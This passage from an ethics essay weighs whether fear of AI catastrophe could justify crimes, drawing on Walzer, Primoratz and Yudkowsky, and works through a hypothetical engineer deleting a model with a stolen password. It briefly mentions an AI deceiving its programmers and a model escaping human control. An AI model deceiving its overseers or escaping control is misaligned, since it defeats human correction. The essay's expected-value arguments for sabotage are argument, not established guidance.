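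The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb had a similar experience. They feared that Germany would get one first, but in November 1944 they learned that Germany had made little progress. By then they no longer controlled the programme, and the United States went on to drop the bombs on Japan.

Leaders can also declare an emergency too soon. In 1939 Churchill invoked "supreme emergency" to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway, through which Germany shipped iron ore. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. The next day Germany invaded Norway, largely in response to the months of British planning, and secured its ore supply for the rest of the war.

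Some philosophers think Walzer allows too much. Primoratz (2013), in *Terrorism is almost always morally unjustified*, would consider violence against innocent people only to stop the extermination or ethnic cleansing of an entire people, and only with good reason to believe that nothing else would work. He knows of no case in history that meets both conditions, and he thinks they should be that hard to meet.

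The two philosophers also differ over how certain one must be. Walzer accepted that leaders in a supreme emergency have to gamble on what might work. The encyclopedia's entry on terrorism objects that his position gives full weight to the horror of the threat but not to the horror of deliberately killing innocent people.

### The conditions applied to AI

Human extinction would be worse than anything Britain faced in 1940, and it would satisfy even Primoratz's strict definition of a disaster. Someone who expects an AI takeover within three years can argue that extinction is imminent, but someone who expects one in twenty years can't. The danger is also harder to confirm than Britain's was. In 1940 anyone could see that German armies had occupied most of western Europe, whereas well-informed people still disagree about whether AI will try to take over.

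The more pessimistic a person is about humanity's prospects, the harder it is for her to show that a crime would work, and so to justify it. If she thinks that almost every plan will fail, she can't also claim to have good reason to expect a kidnapping to succeed. Even if it slightly improved humanity's chances, it would almost certainly not change the outcome. Walzer would let her gamble, but his argument for the bombing assumed that it greatly improved the chance of victory.

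She would also have to show that nothing milder would work as well. The probable failure of a treaty doesn't justify the crime if the crime is even more likely to fail. If other people can negotiate a treaty while she commits the crime, the crime still has to add something to their efforts. The attack on Altman's home instead took up lawful campaigners' time and lost them sympathy.

Walzer also limited who may act. He held that private individuals may attack only their attackers, even to save their own lives, while communities seem to have larger prerogatives. He admitted he wasn't sure he could explain the difference. One reason might be that leaders, unlike a self-appointed defender of humanity, have to answer to other people. Such a person could reply that no government represents all of humanity and that governments are ignoring the danger. That is a reason to put pressure on governments,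 but it doesn't make that person's judgement more reliable.

Both sides of a conflict can claim an emergency. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron asks whether our enemies could invoke supreme emergency too. The head of an AI company might hide dangerous test results from regulators to stay ahead of a careless rival, and an activist might forge results to stop him, each deceiving the public to protect it from the other.

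### When the act might work

The argument that a crime would fail doesn't apply to one that might succeed. Suppose an engineer is convinced that her company's new model will escape human control within days. Her managers have dismissed her evidence and the regulator hasn't replied. She could use a colleague's password to delete the only copy. Another company may build something similar later, but she thinks deleting this model would raise humanity's chance of survival by 20 percentage points.

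By the engineer's own estimates, the danger is extreme and imminent, the act has a good chance of helping, and she has tried everything milder. She would betray her colleague and destroy valuable property, but nobody would get hurt. On a sliding scale, that is easy to justify. If she had to poison her colleague to get the password, the same reasoning might justify murder. The conditions that ruled out the pessimist's kidnapping would not rule out this killing, unless the engineer has reason to doubt her estimates.

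### "More likely you've made a mistake"

In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed that people follow some rules even when breaking them seems right. His first example is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to be justified.

The idea came partly from thinking about how to build AI. If an unfinished AI concludes that it should deceive its programmers, something has probably gone wrong with its goals. The programmers would want it to shut down at once, without first calculating whether shutting down was a good idea, because the same fault could distort that calculation.

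Yudkowsky gave two reasons for applying similar rules to people. The first is that humans run on "corrupted hardware", meaning that a person's brain can mislead her about when a crime serves the greater good. The second is that some kinds of act have a history of going badly wrong for reasons that the people who chose them never considered. He didn't rule out that robbing a bank could do more good than harm, but that possibility doesn't justify the robbery, just as the possibility of winning doesn't justify buying a lottery ticket.

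The engineer's case shows how this works with some invented numbers. Out of 100,000 engineers, suppose that 100 face a real emergency and 90 of those recognise it. Of the other 99,900, 2% wrongly become convinced that they face one, which is 1,998 people. The chance that a convinced engineer is right is then

90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3%.

She may feel certain, but so do the 1,998. Unless her evidence is better than theirs, she is probably mistaken.

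Being probably mistaken isn't a decisive reason to hold back, however, when the stakes are this high. If a needless deletion cost only money, a 4.3% chance of being right would be plenty. The rule also needs Yudkowsky's other reason, that mistakes can do damage nobody foresaw. Say that a needless deletion lowers humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, because the company stops trusting its safety staff and locks them out. The expected change is

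0.043 × 20 − 0.957 × 1 ≈ −0.1 percentage points,

so she should leave the model alone. If a mistake cost only half a point, she should delete it. Firm rules therefore make most sense for acts like murder and fraud, where a mistake does lasting harm. If she could cut the power for an afternoon instead, a mistake would cost far less, and the case for an unbreakable rule would be weaker.

Yudkowsky expected the objection that she can simply include her own unreliability in the calculation, as these figures do. He distrusted it because the same brain does the new calculation, and it may be no more honest the second time. He thought people should at least decide whether they are wiser than their ethics before they are tempted. He had also noticed that people who revise their moral rules for a complicated modern world nearly always loosen them, while he had needed to make his own stricter than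 the ones he grew up with.

He had in mind people who told him to lie about the future of AI to win more support. He wrote that none of them mentioned how a liar has to protect a lie from every truth that might expose it. These are one man's observations, and he may remember the worst arguments most clearly. Still, people should be suspicious if each new moral insight they have permits something they already wanted to do.

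### The Norwegian ferry

Immediately after giving his rule about murder, Yudkowsky described a case that seems to break it. During the Second World War, Germany used a captured plant in Norway to produce heavy water for its atomic research. In February 1944 a shipment was due to cross a lake on the ferry *Hydro*. Knut Haukelid and three other men slipped on board to sabotage it, but the watchman found them. Haukelid told him they were hiding from the Gestapo, and he agreed to overlook them. Haukelid considered warning the watchman, decided this might endanger the mission, and shook his hand instead. The ferry sank in the deepest part of the lake. Eighteen people died and 29 survived.

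Haukelid left a man who had helped him on a ship that he was about to sink. Yudkowsky hoped desperately never to face such a choice, but wrote that he "can't say a word against it". If the rule doesn't forbid what Haukelid did, it is hard to see how it would restrain someone who believes that far more than one war is at stake. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky declined to endorse injunctions that would bind people in every possible situation, because he thought there might be situations in which people should break them. But he gave no test for recognising such an exception.

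Sinking the ferry differed from most schemes to save the world. The saboteurs had a clear reason to expect success, because heavy water at the bottom of a deep lake was of little use to Germany. They were part of an Allied operation, and they didn't need anyone on board to die. Walzer thinks soldiers may attack an important military target even if they foresee civilian deaths, provided they accept danger themselves to reduce those deaths. Norwegian commandos had accepted such danger in 1943, when they attacked the heavy water plant on the ground because an air raid was more likely to injure civilians. Thirty-four people had died in a first attempt, but the second destroyed the plant's equipment without casualties.

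By Walzer's standard, Haukelid should have warned the watchman if doing so would have endangered only the saboteurs. But Walzer doesn't require soldiers to take risks that would almost certainly doom the mission. Haukelid had to judge on the spot whether a warning would have done that.

Yudkowsky noted that Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb. The saboteurs could still have been right to act on what they knew. If the shipment gave Germany even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a bomb that would kill 100,000 people, sinking it would save 100 lives on average. But if Yudkowsky is right, eighteen people probably died to prevent something that wasn't going to happen, even though the saboteurs had a good plan and a government behind them. A person planning to sabotage an AI company would usually have neither a good plan nor a government's support.

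### A firm rule under stress

A person deciding whether a plan is dignified still has to judge whether it would help humanity survive. If she has a rule never to kill people or deceive donors, she only needs to know what kind of act it is, which is usually much easier to see when she is frightened. The rule also stays the same if she becomes more hopeful, whereas Yudkowsky's argument about integrity loses force as success becomes more likely. Other people can also rely on such rules, so a colleague who knows that she never falsifies results doesn't have to keep asking how likely she thinks doom is.

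People have to choose such rules carefully. A rule never to break the law would forbid peaceful sit-ins, and a rule never to betray an employer would stop the engineer from reporting a hidden danger. Even good rules can conflict, as when she has promised confidentiality but has a duty to warn the public. Nobody seems to have tested whether frightened people are better at keeping firm rules than at judging what is dignified. A rule works only if people keep it even when doing so feels wrong, and some people won't do that.

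A consequentialist will also ask why anyone should keep a rule when breaking it would save everybody. Richard Brandt and Brad Hooker judge moral rules by the results of adopting them, and they think the best set includes a rule to prevent disaster even if that means breaking another rule. Stephen Nathanson uses the same kind of theory to defend an absolute ban on attacking civilians. He argues that people would apply an exception for emergencies arbitrarily, and that each use would make the next one easier. C. A. J. Coady also worries about a slippery slope, and he considers the exception too dangerous to offer publicly, even if it is meant only for rare cases.

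Brandt and Hooker's exception for disasters poses a serious difficulty for people who expect AI catastrophe. Most people will rarely, if ever, have reason to invoke it, but someone who thinks everyone will probably die within ten years could invoke it every day. The exception would be safer if her use of it depended on something besides her own forecast.

For example, the engineer could show her evidence to two colleagues who doubt that doom is likely. Suppose each would be convinced 80% of the time if the emergency were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, and that their errors are independent. If both are convinced, the chance that she is right rises from 4.3% to about 74%. Even if deleting the model by mistake would still lower humanity's chance of survival by a full percentage point, deleting it would now raise that chance by about 15 points on average. The colleagues may share some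 of her blind spots, so the true figures would probably be lower. But three engineers, two of them known sceptics, would also have a better chance of persuading the managers, and might not need to steal a password.
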